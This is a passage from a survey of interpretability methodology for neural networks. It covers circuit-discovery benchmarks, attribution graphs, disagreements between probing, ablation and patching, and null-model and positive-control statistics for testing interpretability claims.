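| EAP-IG, between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, between activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

EAP-IG between inputs did best on average across the benchmark. Circuits made of whole nodes did poorly, since including a node brings in all its outgoing edges. Surprisingly, exact edge patching, which EAP is supposed to approximate, did worse than EAP on Qwen and worse than random scores at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples because it is slow, and that effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many edges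 together.

A shared task in late 2025 invited other teams to beat these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining the scores of several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable both worked particularly well. The benefit of filtering fits the variance study, because an edge that matters on only some prompts is more likely to drop out of the circuit when the prompts change.

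A good benchmark score reveals little about the algorithm, because the benchmark measures whether a method finds the right edges and doesn't require an explanation of what the components do.

### Attribution graphs

Attention heads and MLPs are hard to label with a single role because each may do several jobs. *Circuit Tracing*, published by researchers at Anthropic in March 2025, describes a method that uses learned internal features as the nodes instead. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

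One way to find a circuit starts with training a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original about half the time.

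To explain a single prompt, the researchers correct the replacement by adding an error term at every layer and position, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version. They also hold the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected model then reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph. The researchers prune the weak edges, group similar features and label the groups.

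The correction makes the match exact, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. The graph does not explain influence that flows through an error term. Because the attention weights are fixed, it also cannot show why a head attended where it did.

The evidence comes from interventions on the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin", and its graph has a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that, at least on this prompt, the model identifies the state before answering.

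The Anthropic researchers report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs capture only part of the mechanism. The published examples are therefore selected from the successes. The doubts about whether sparse autoencoders find the right features also apply to transcoders, because both methods assume that features are sparse and linear.

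### Whether one mechanism can still be singled out

A realist about mechanisms can accept all these results but deny that they show anything about the network. The network's weights determine every activation and the outcome of every possible intervention, so there is a fact about how it reaches its answer. On this view, thousands of explanations pass the tests because the tests are too weak, and better tests or a preference for simplicity would leave only one.

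Better tests remove many competing explanations. If a network has two sub-circuits that each suffice for the behaviour, either one passes a test of faithfulness, but only the two together pass a test of completeness. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria from the theory of causal abstraction, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify leaving out any component. Many of the 85 XOR circuits would probably fail these criteria.

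Simplicity is less helpful for choosing between circuits. In the XOR experiments, selecting for the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation, and Méloux and colleagues ask why one extra node should rule out a completely different account. Which circuit is smallest also depends on the ablation used, as the transformer that counts the letter "x" shows. Researchers can therefore use simplicity to choose a circuit only after they have decided what the circuit is supposed to explain.

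Researchers can also describe the same computation with different variables. Suppose one neuron computes *A* + *B*, and the output is true when this sum is 1. One researcher says that the network counts its true inputs. Another says that it computes "*A* or *B*" (the sum is at least 1) and "*A* and *B*" (the sum is 2) and checks that only the first holds. Both descriptions are correct for every value the neuron normally takes. A stricter test could favour the count, because no value of the neuron makes "and" true while "or" is false, so the second algorithm has a state that the network cannot match. But this counts against the second description only if an algorithm's variables have to be independently adjustable, which is a requirement that people impose on explanations and cannot derive from the network.

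The realist reply therefore succeeds for claims about causes. Once the inputs, units, ablation and metric are fixed, there is a correct answer about which components affect the behaviour, and enough interventions would reveal it. The reply succeeds only partly for claims about the algorithm, because some of the remaining explanations describe the same events differently.

In practice, researchers cannot run enough interventions to test a circuit fully. Checking the completeness of the indirect-object circuit would mean testing 2²⁶ sets of heads, about 67 million, and the greedy search has already found sets on which the circuit fails. A researcher who finds several circuits that pass can report the edges they share and treat the rest as undecided. If she only wants to predict what an edit will do, and all the circuits predict the same result, she may not need to choose between them.

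## Where the four kinds of evidence disagree

Different ways of studying the same network can give results that seem to contradict each other. A unit may hold information that never affects the output, or removing it may change nothing even though it can produce the behaviour by itself. We can see how such results can all be correct in a network small enough to work out by hand.

### One tiny network, four analyses

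*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example of a network that computes its answer through two redundant pathways. The version below extends it. The input *Z* and the hidden unit *C* are additions for illustration. Both inputs are 0 or 1, and the network computes

*A* = *X*, *B* = *X*, *C* = *Z*, output = min(1, *A* + *B*).

The output always equals *X*, and *Z* has no effect on it.

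| Analysis | *X*, copied by *A* and *B* | *Z*, copied by *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the output at *X* = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fall in the output after removing one copy, at *X* = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fall in the output after removing every copy, at *X* = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rise in the output after patching a 1 into one copy, at *X* = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Accuracy of a probe | 100% | 100% |
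| Share of the activation variance | ⅔ | ⅓ |

The two attribution scores for *X* differ because the output has a ceiling of 1. At *X* = 1, *A* and *B* sum to 2, so lowering *X* slightly would leave the output at 1, and the gradient is 0. Along the path from 0 to 1, the slope is 2 until *X* reaches ½ and 0 after that, so its average is 1.

The interventions differ because *A* and *B* can replace each other, which makes each of them sufficient for the output but not necessary.

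A probe recovers *Z* perfectly from *C*. If all four inputs are equally likely, each hidden unit has a variance of ¼, so *C* accounts for a third of the total variance. Principal component analysis would find two components, the shared direction of *A* and *B* and the direction of *C*. Nothing about the arrangement of the activations shows that the output does not depend on *C*.

To test a circuit, we can set every unit outside it to 0. Under this test, the circuits {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all give the right output on every ordinary input. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between {*A*} and {*B*}. The paper proves that no preference can break this tie if it treats the two units alike, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

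Intervening on single units can distinguish these circuits. When *X* = 1 and we set *A* to 0, the network still outputs 1, but the circuit {*A*} outputs 0. When *X* = 0 and we set *A* to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {*B*} outputs 0. Setting *B* instead gives the same results with the roles reversed. Both {*A*, *B*} and {*A*, *B*, *C*} match the network every time, and {*A*, *B*} is the smallest circuit that does.

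### Different questions and failed methods

The numbers in the table don't conflict, since each is the exact value of a different quantity. They appear to conflict only if we call all of them the "importance" of *X*.

A method can also wrongly estimate the quantity it is meant to measure. Gradient-based approximations of patching do this when small changes to the clean run leave the output unchanged. In this example, they would estimate that replacing *X* with 0 has no effect, although it lowers the output by 1.

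*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* divides such problems into four kinds. In two of them, the method fails to answer the question it was designed to answer. Estimation error means that the result varies too much with the data or the random seed, and misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. The third kind is non-identifiability, as with the three circuits on ordinary inputs. The fourth is a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim, which can occur even when the measurement is accurate.

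When two methods disagree, researchers can check whether one has failed or the two measure different things by computing exactly, on a sample of cases, the quantity each method is meant to estimate. For example, they can patch an edge to check a gradient estimate of its effect, but this doesn't test whether a probe is right about what an activation encodes.

### Attention heads that pass three tests and fail the fourth

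Researchers often assign a role to an attention head, such as selecting addition, because it is necessary for a behaviour, holds readable information about the task, and repairs the damage when they restore it after an ablation. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested whether a head with all three properties can also transfer the operation to another prompt. The study used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five kinds of short question, about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. It applied four tests:

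1. Necessity: set a head's output to zero and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls, compared with the fall on other kinds of question.
2. Decodability: train a simple probe to identify the kind of question from the outputs of the selected heads.
3. Same-prompt repair: ablate the head, restore its original output at the prompt positions or the answer positions only, and measure how much of the damage disappears.
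4. Cross-prompt transfer: copy the head's output from a prompt that asks for one operation into a matching prompt that asks for another, and check whether the model switches to the first operation.

Questions put to Qwen about clock times seemed a promising case. Ablating the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop in log-probability on any other kind of question was 0.486. For the leading head alone, restoring its output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the ablation damage, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired 6%.

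Quirke then copied this head's output from a question that required adding hours into a matching one that required subtracting them. The log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 in a control where both questions required the same operation, so the first increase does not by itself show that the head's output transfers addition. The log-probabilities of other candidate answers rose too, including impossible ones. The head's output seems to carry general context from the source prompt.

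The table shows this head and others that passed the repair test at the prompt positions.

| Model and questions | Damage repaired | Change in the source answer's log-probability | Result of the transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparisons (first head) | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparisons (second head) | 1.04 | −0.015 | Slightly wrong direction |
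| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved about as much |

The heads with no effect may add nearly the same vector to every prompt of the same kind. If so, zero ablation would exaggerate their importance, and copying their output from another such prompt would change little or nothing. Mean ablation would help test this.

Two of the three passes are also weaker than they look. Probes on the selected heads identified the kind of question with 76% to 93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the kinds at least as well. The necessity result can depend on the metric. One Qwen head seemed specific to arithmetic when Quirke measured log-probabilities, but when the model generated answers, ablating that head spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of the answers to another kind of question.

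The study then moved from heads to a direction in the residual stream. On Qwen prompts of the form (*a* ± *b*) × *c*, a probe could easily tell whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Quirke added the direction that separates the two while the model generated its answer, to make it switch operations. It gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 trials in each direction. With no successes in 32 trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is

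1 − 0.025^(1/32) ≈ 0.109,

well below the success rate of 0.30 that Quirke had set in advance as a reference. Prompts of the form (*a* ± *b*) + *c* also gave 0 of 32. This makes a large effect of this direction unlikely, but a success rate of 5% or 10% is still possible. For the multiplication prompts, the intervention was also nearly inert in one of the two directions, so that half of the result is weaker. An attempt to repeat the experiment on Llama failed before any intervention took place, so it is not evidence for or against.

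A negative result is informative only if the test would have detected a transferable state had one existed. Quirke ran two positive controls. In the first, Quirke averaged a vector from worked examples and added it to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task, which raised success on comparison tasks from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector never succeeded when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite operation. In the second, Quirke trained three very small transformers, each with a different random seed, on addition and subtraction modulo 10. One stored the operation in a compact state, and adding the right direction overrode the prompt's instruction 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two did not form such a state, so they could not be used to test the method.

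The main experiment required an attention head in a real model to override an explicit instruction, and neither control involved this. Quirke therefore leaves open the possibility that a transferable state exists. The full transfer test also covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, with 25 questions of each type, and many of the results lack confidence intervals.

The four tests measure different things, so the first three results remain valid even though the fourth was negative. Those three results support the claim that this head's output is needed while the model processes the prompt, but not the claim that this head selects addition.

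### Heads that drive the answer and heads that encode the concept

The choice of test can also determine which attention heads a researcher studies. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) ranked the heads of four Llama and Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, by two criteria. The prompts showed a few examples of a relation, such as "hot → cold" for antonyms, and left the last one for the model to complete. They covered seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in French or Spanish, and multiple choice.

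The causal ranking used prompts whose examples had been mismatched so that the relation disappeared. Each head was scored by how much restoring its average output from intact prompts raised the probability of the right answer. The geometric ranking used representational similarity analysis. A head scored highly if its outputs were more alike for prompts with the same relation, regardless of format, than for prompts with different relations.

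The two rankings shared no heads in their top five in any of the models, and between zero and four heads in their top 20. The two sets lay in similar layers, so comparing only the layers would have missed the difference.

Opiełka and colleagues then added up the outputs of the top heads in each ranking and used the resulting vectors to steer the models. One prompt mixed antonym examples with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". Without steering, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" 2%. The table shows the effect of each vector, by the format of the antonym prompts it was built from.

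| Format of the antonym prompts | Vector from the causal heads | Vector from the geometric heads |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" rose by 56 points | "sweet" rose by 49 points |
| Open questions in French | Beginnings of French words rose most | "sweet" rose by 54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket rose by 53 points | "sweet" rose by 35 points |

The vector from the causal heads therefore combined the relation with the format, while the vector from the geometric heads had a more consistent effect. However, the geometric vector had little effect on prompts without examples. It could strengthen a relation already present in the prompt but not introduce one. Its gains were also usually smaller when the formats matched.

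Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things, and they appear to disagree because the phrase "the heads that represent antonyms" is used for both. A researcher who wants to know which heads make the model give an antonym in these prompts needs the causal ranking, while one who wants to know where the model encodes the relation independently of format needs the geometric ranking.

How the two sets of heads interact is unknown. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the geometric heads may detect the relation and the causal heads act on it, or that the geometric heads may be a backup that the model rarely needs. The patching experiment restored one head at a time, so it would have missed geometric heads that affect the answer only as a group. Restoring several together would test for this.

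### Readable reasoning that the answer may not need

Latent reasoning models do some of their intermediate reasoning without writing it out. Before answering, the model repeatedly feeds one of its own activations, called a thought, back in as the next input. Earlier work found that in the model Coconut, trained on questions about paths through a graph, successive thoughts gave more weight to nodes on the way to the target. This resembled breadth-first search, which explores all branches of a graph level by level. In another model, CODI, words decoded from the thoughts matched intermediate results in arithmetic problems.

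Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained versions of Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 small, along with a control. The control followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned filler tokens in place of the "thoughts", the activations that Coconut feeds back into the model. It showed the same search-like pattern as Coconut. On arithmetic, words decoded from its filler positions matched more intermediate results than words decoded from CODI's thoughts, although it solved only 26.4% of the problems, compared with CODI's 41.8%. The patterns are real, but since they also appear in a model that feeds no activations back, they are not evidence that this feedback produced them.

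The researchers also removed the thoughts, or the filler tokens, when testing the trained models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last row is for a version of Coconut trained with a partly shuffled schedule.

| Model | Graph, with thoughts | Graph, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
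| Filler-token control | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut, shuffled schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

On the graph task, Coconut showed the search pattern, but removing its thoughts did not impair its answers. This does not show that the thoughts were unused, because another pathway might have taken over, as *B* does for *A* in the tiny network. Aswal and colleagues therefore ran the models on a different question and patched in the thoughts from the original one. This did nothing to restore the original answer on the graph task. The thoughts therefore look more like *C* than *A*, although the other question was still in the prompt and may have outweighed them.

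They also amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the training loss was most sensitive. At high strengths, this changed Coconut's graph answers more often than amplifying random directions. They conclude that the influence of thoughts is a matter of degree. But the strengths went up to 100 times the normal value, so this result shows only that later computation can respond to these directions, which it may not do in ordinary runs.

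On arithmetic with the shuffled schedule, removing the thoughts raised accuracy from 30.8% to 39.1%, yet patching in all the thoughts from the original question was the most effective way to restore the model's original output. Both results can be true because patching measures whether the thoughts influence the answer, while the change in accuracy measures whether that influence helps. In this model, the thoughts seem to influence the answer strongly, but often for the worse.

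The models were small, each trained for one task and limited to six thoughts, so other latent reasoning models may use their thoughts differently.

### Attribution scores that agree with one another

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attribution scores with the effects of interventions. They ran GPT-2 small on sentences from film reviews and used a sparse autoencoder to convert the activation at each sentence's last token into 32,768 latents. They trained two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer, to predict sentiment from the latents, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input to score each latent's contribution to the probes' outputs. For the interventions, they raised 116 of the latents one at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus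 its score for "awful".

For the probe with a hidden layer, the three attribution methods had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other. Their correlations with the size of the steering effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of the effects were slightly negative and not significant. Agreement between the attribution methods therefore did not show that they could predict the effects of intervening on the model.

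Part of the gap arises because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions change GPT-2. A probe may rely on a latent that GPT-2 ignores, just as a probe can recover *Z* from the tiny network. SHAP values are exact for the linear probe, yet their correlation with the size of the steering effects was only 0.26. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this design to find out whether the latents matter to the language model as well as to the probe, so it cannot show that SHAP explains the probe badly.

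The failure on direction has a further cause. For the linear probe, the score of latent *j*, averaged over the test sentences, is

Φⱼ = *w*ⱼ (*x̄*ⱼ − μⱼ),

where *w*ⱼ is the probe's weight, *x̄*ⱼ is the latent's mean activation over 2,000 test sentences, and μⱼ is its mean over 100 background sentences. Both sets are random samples from the same dataset, so the difference between the means is largely sampling noise, and its sign is close to arbitrary. Suppose a latent has a weight of 2, a background mean of 0.50 and a test mean of 0.48. Its average score is −0.04, even though raising the latent always makes the probe's prediction more positive.

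This would explain why the probe's weights alone predicted the direction of the steering effects fairly well (0.41) while the averaged SHAP scores did not (−0.05). The averaged scores correctly compare the average test sentence with the average background sentence, but they don't show which way a latent pushes the output. Scores for individual sentences avoid this averaging. Among latents active in a sentence, their correlation with the direction of ablation effects for the linear probe was 0.14, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores.

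Xie and Al-Moubayed tested the methods against a known answer by editing the sentences. They either added a short clause with a sentiment word to the end of a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. They then checked whether the attribution scores ranked the latents that had changed above randomly chosen ones. SHAP did so with a probability of 0.79 for insertions but 0.52 for deletions (chance is 0.5), even though GPT-2's own scores had moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletion pairs.

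The deletion result is this study's most likely case of a method failing to answer the question the researchers used it for. The researchers suggest that a deletion makes small changes to many latents, none large enough to stand out. The position of the edit may also matter, because the insertions changed the end of the sentence, where the researchers read the latents, while a deleted word could be anywhere. Deleting words only near the end would help separate these explanations.

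## What each kind of result can refute

Xie and Al-Moubayed could tell that SHAP did badly on deletions because they had edited the sentences themselves and knew which latents had changed. Most interpretability claims can't be checked against a known answer, so researchers have to decide in advance what evidence would count against them. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field has relied too much on intuition and striking pictures. They call for hypotheses that an experiment could show to be false, and build an example in four stages about neurons that respond selectively to one feature of an image, such as curves.

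1. Very weak: selective neurons are the "foundation" of how networks function. Nobody can say what it would mean for this to be false.
2. Weak: if selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist. This could be false, but finding some means little unless we know how many to expect by chance.
3. Average: if the network needs selective neurons for its accuracy, ablating them should lower it.
4. Strong: the loss should be proportional to a neuron's selectivity and should occur on images that contain its feature, such as round objects. If the network relies more on directions spread across many neurons, ablating one of those should do more damage than ablating single neurons.

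The strong version includes a rival hypothesis with its own prediction, so a single study can support one and count against the other.

The test of a falsifiable claim can still be too easy to pass. Philosophers of science call a test severe if a false claim would probably fail it. An interpretability method therefore provides a severe test only if it would probably not give a positive result when the mechanism is absent. Suppose a probe reads sentiment from the film-review transformer with 78% accuracy, and the same probe reaches 77% on a copy with random weights. The 78% result barely supports the claim that training produced a representation of sentiment, because the probe does almost as well without training. Saliency maps have the same problem if they barely change when we randomise the weights.

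### Four claims and what would count against them

| Evidence | Claim it can test | Refuting result | Result that refutes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Replacing "not" changes *m* more than replacing any other word | Replacing another word changes *m* more | Two networks get the same scores. Their mechanisms may still differ. |
| Ablation | The network needs this head to keep *m* within 1 point of its normal value | *m* stays within 1 point without the head | *m* does not change at all, when the claim is only that the head is involved. Another pathway may have taken over. |
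| Decoding | A weighted sum of the activation predicts the label on at least 90% of new reviews | Accuracy is clearly below 90% | A linear probe fails, when the claim is that the layer holds the information in some form. |
| Circuit | These components and connections predict *m* under a stated set of interventions | The prediction fails on a new intervention from that set | The circuit passes. Rival circuits may pass too. |

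Occlusion and Shapley values use only the network's outputs, and integrated gradients uses only the slopes of the function from input to output. These methods therefore give identical scores to networks that behave identically. Leavitt and Morcos treat this property, which earlier work named implementation invariance, as a virtue, but it also means that the scores cannot show which of several mechanisms a network uses to compute the same function. For example, one network might compute exclusive or as "*A* or *B*, but not both" and another as "*A* without *B*, or *B* without *A*". At the input (1, 0), with a baseline of (0, 0), *A* has a Shapley value of 1 and *B* a value of 0 in both networks. A method without this invariance might give the two networks different scores, but the difference could come from an arbitrary detail such as the scaling of the weights.

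If ablating a component barely changes a network's performance, the result refutes the claim that the network needs the component, but not the claim that the network uses it. Leavitt and Morcos describe a network trained to predict words, in which Radford and colleagues found a neuron that tracked sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest ablated the neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before. The network did not need the neuron to detect sentiment, but the neuron may still contribute when it is intact.

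*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives some idea of how often a null ablation misleads. In tests on 405 internal features, ablation supported the proposed link to a concept for 183, and activation supported it for 100 of the other 222. Some of these 100 may be false positives, because activating a feature can switch on a pathway that is normally dormant. Even so, a single null ablation is not enough reason to dismiss a feature. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise argues that ablating a single direction does not test necessity, since other directions may carry the same information.

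When a probe fails to decode information from a layer, the failure refutes only the claim that this kind of probe can read it there. Suppose a layer stores two yes-or-no facts along separate directions: whether the adjective is favourable, and whether the review negates it. The verdict is positive if exactly one of them is true. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, while a probe with a hidden layer can classify all four. The linear probe would therefore fail even though the layer contains the information. The larger probe may have combined the two facts itself, so its success would not show that the network had worked out the verdict by this layer. The network also may not use information that a probe can decode, as amnesic probing showed for phrase boundaries in BERT.

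A circuit implies predictions about many interventions, so it can fail in many ways. A failure has to be judged under the ablation that the claim specifies, since Miller and colleagues found that the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. A pass is harder to interpret because many circuits can pass the same test. In the small XOR network, 85 circuits gave the right answer on every input.

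A claim about a circuit is also easier to refute if the researchers specify what each part does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) observe that many studies locate a component with a causal effect but don't specify how it operates. They compare this with research on speech, where neuroscientists had long known where in the brain the circuits lie but understood the parts better only after proposing the steps of the computation. Researchers who propose what a part does can predict which kind of damage will produce which error, not just that damage there will matter.

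### Running the analysis on a network that lacks the mechanism

For many methods, researchers can test severity directly by repeating the analysis on a null model, a network or dataset known to lack the mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a statistical test:

1. Analyse the trained network and record a score *T*, such as a probe's accuracy.
2. Build *B* null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights *B* times.
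3. Repeat the whole analysis on each, including the training of any probe.
4. Compute

*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least *T*) / (*B* + 1).

If the trained network were another draw from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *B* + 1 networks, so *p* would be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time. If 2 of 20 null models match the trained network, *p* is 3/21, or 0.14. If none do, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, the smallest value possible with *B* = 20. With *B* = 100, the smallest value is 0.0099. A low *B* limits how strong the evidence can be, but the test is still valid.

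Different null models answer different questions.

| Null model | Question |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Would an untrained network with this architecture give the same result? |
| Random weights in some blocks only | Does the result depend on what these blocks learned, or do the remaining parts, such as the token embeddings, already provide it? |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the result depend on particular coordinates, such as individual neurons? |
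| Shuffled labels | Would the procedure reach this score with labels unrelated to the inputs? |

A badly chosen null model can make the test uninformative. Rotating the activations does not change a linear probe's best accuracy, so every null model would tie with the trained network and *p* would be 1, whatever the network had learned. Shuffled labels make the test too easy to pass. Even a probe on a random network can easily outperform one trained on shuffled labels, because words such as "dull" predict sentiment whether or not the network has been trained.

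### Probes on a hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 null models for each. In the first task, linear probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each BERT layer's average activation over the sentence. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the same layer in randomly initialised copies of BERT.

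As with the autoencoders that Heap and colleagues trained on random networks, the words themselves can account for such a score, and comparing it with guessing credits the network with what the words contribute. Still, the result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks, measured as an effect size, grew clearly in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might detect it.

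The second task was to label each word's part of speech, with probes trained on 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, and only these did significantly better than random networks. The advantage over random networks was also much smaller than the advantage over always guessing the most common label. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is available from the token embeddings and remains after they pass through random layers, so the comparison with random networks measures what training added.

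For the third task, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The null models kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the transformer blocks. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates (*R*² ≈ 0.45). Passing them through random blocks reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained blocks did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the null models.

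That number means the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference was modest, and most of what the probe could read was already in the embeddings. The experiment therefore undermines the claim that the later layers construct most of the map. It does not suggest that the model's knowledge of places is an artefact, because training had shaped the embeddings too.

Beating a null model rules out only the explanation that the null model represents. For example, a sentiment probe could outperform probes trained on a thousand random networks and still be detecting enthusiasm instead of sentiment.

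### Testing many layers and many hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats the salmon study's mistake of running many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. It runs 300 film-review sentences through a randomly initialised BERT and correlates the sentiment labels with the principal components of every layer. Several correlations have *p* below 0.05. With 240 tests and no real effect, we would expect about 12 to fall below that threshold by chance.

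The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests, so more tests require more null models. If a researcher tests 12 layers against 100 random networks, the smallest possible corrected value is 12/101, or about 0.12, so no layer can pass at the 0.05 level. She would need at least 239 random networks. Alternatively, she can compare the trained network's best score across the 12 layers with the best score from each random network. This is a single test of whether any layer stands out, so 20 random networks are enough, provided that scores are comparable across layers.

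*Refit the Probe* uses the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With 500 random directions as the null, the smallest possible *p*-value before correction was about 0.002. All eight main ablation tests had corrected *p*-values of at most 0.02.

*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) shows that strict controls can rule out most of the results that first appear to support geometric hypotheses. Of the 141 hypotheses it tested on models trained on biological data, about 40 gave results in the predicted direction. Roughly 27 of these passed their main null control, and fewer than 15 passed a stricter one.

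These corrections assume that the researcher knows how many tests she will run. But she often chooses the next intervention after seeing the last result. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes measures of a causal claim's uncertainty that stay valid under this kind of adaptive search.

### When a negative result means something

A failed measurement and an absent effect can produce the same number. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion in audio, makes this point about physiological recordings, and it also applies to ablations. If a model answers almost no questions correctly, removing a head cannot lower its accuracy much, even if the head is important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) therefore recommends measuring log-probabilities, which can still fall when accuracy is already near zero.

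A negative result needs at least an interval showing which effects it has not ruled out. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of how AI agents recover from failed software tools, compared a warning about the specific fault with a general call for caution. Agents completed 40 of 114 tasks with the specific warning and 43 with the general one. The difference was −2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −11.4 to 6.1, so the specific warning could have been appreciably worse than the general one or somewhat better. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 18 points or more, and it does not call the two warnings equivalent. The result of 0 operation switches out of 32 in Quirke's experiment needed an upper limit for the same reason.

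Even a narrow interval counts against an effect only if the method can detect that effect. Researchers can check this with a positive control, a case where the mechanism is known to be present. As a positive control for its ablation test, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* removed the direction that most strongly affects the score of a concept's own word, which should harm predictions of that word more than other predictions. The test detected this harm for 79% and 100% of the features in two layers of Pythia-160m, but for only 55% and 7% in two layers of the larger Pythia-410m.

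At the layer that gave the last figure, for 93% of the features, removing the direction harmed predictions of the concept's word less than it harmed other predictions. The manipulation therefore did not work as intended, so the figure reflects more than an insensitive test. The paper uses the control only for Pythia-160m, so for Pythia-410m it is unclear whether a null ablation result is due to the feature or the test.

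Besides positive controls, a study needs enough data at the level of its claim. In the audio study, the controls passed and the result was null, but the researchers then calculated that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual.

### Networks with a known answer

The strongest control for a circuit-finding method is a whole network whose mechanism is known. A tool called Tracr can produce such networks by compiling short programs into transformer weights. But most weights in compiled networks are zero, and none of their features are in superposition, so a method that works on them may fail on a trained network.

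In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead train networks to follow a chosen program. During training, they run interchange interventions and penalise the network if its output differs from the program's. They also swap activations in components outside the intended circuit and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, a network trained to compute 3*x* + 2 could match the program on every swap of the program's variables while components outside the circuit still affected the answer. A third penalty keeps the output correct when nothing is swapped.

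The collection has 86 networks, and Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of them. ACDC ranked the true edges better than a method that learns which components to keep (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, which mostly used circuits that people had identified by hand, found no significant difference between the two. Plain EAP did poorly. EAP-IG did not differ significantly from ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is as good. A null result cannot support that conclusion without a confidence interval, particularly with only 16 networks.

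EAP's results suggest that a method can fail on these small networks and still be faithful on large ones, contrary to what Gupta and colleagues argue. They found that their networks have very small gradients, possibly because they trained them until every swap gave the right answer, and EAP depends on gradients. In the MIB benchmark, EAP did nearly as well as the best method on GPT-2 small. A network with a known mechanism can therefore be unrealistic in a way that handicaps one method. The known circuits are also an imperfect answer key, because setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the output in some networks.

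*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) plants circuits in real language models. It fine-tunes a model through small added modules, using examples of one behaviour to update only a reserved set of units. Any circuit for the behaviour should then lie inside that set. The researchers check this by ablating the set on new prompts. They know which set contains the circuit, but not which units within it form the circuit.

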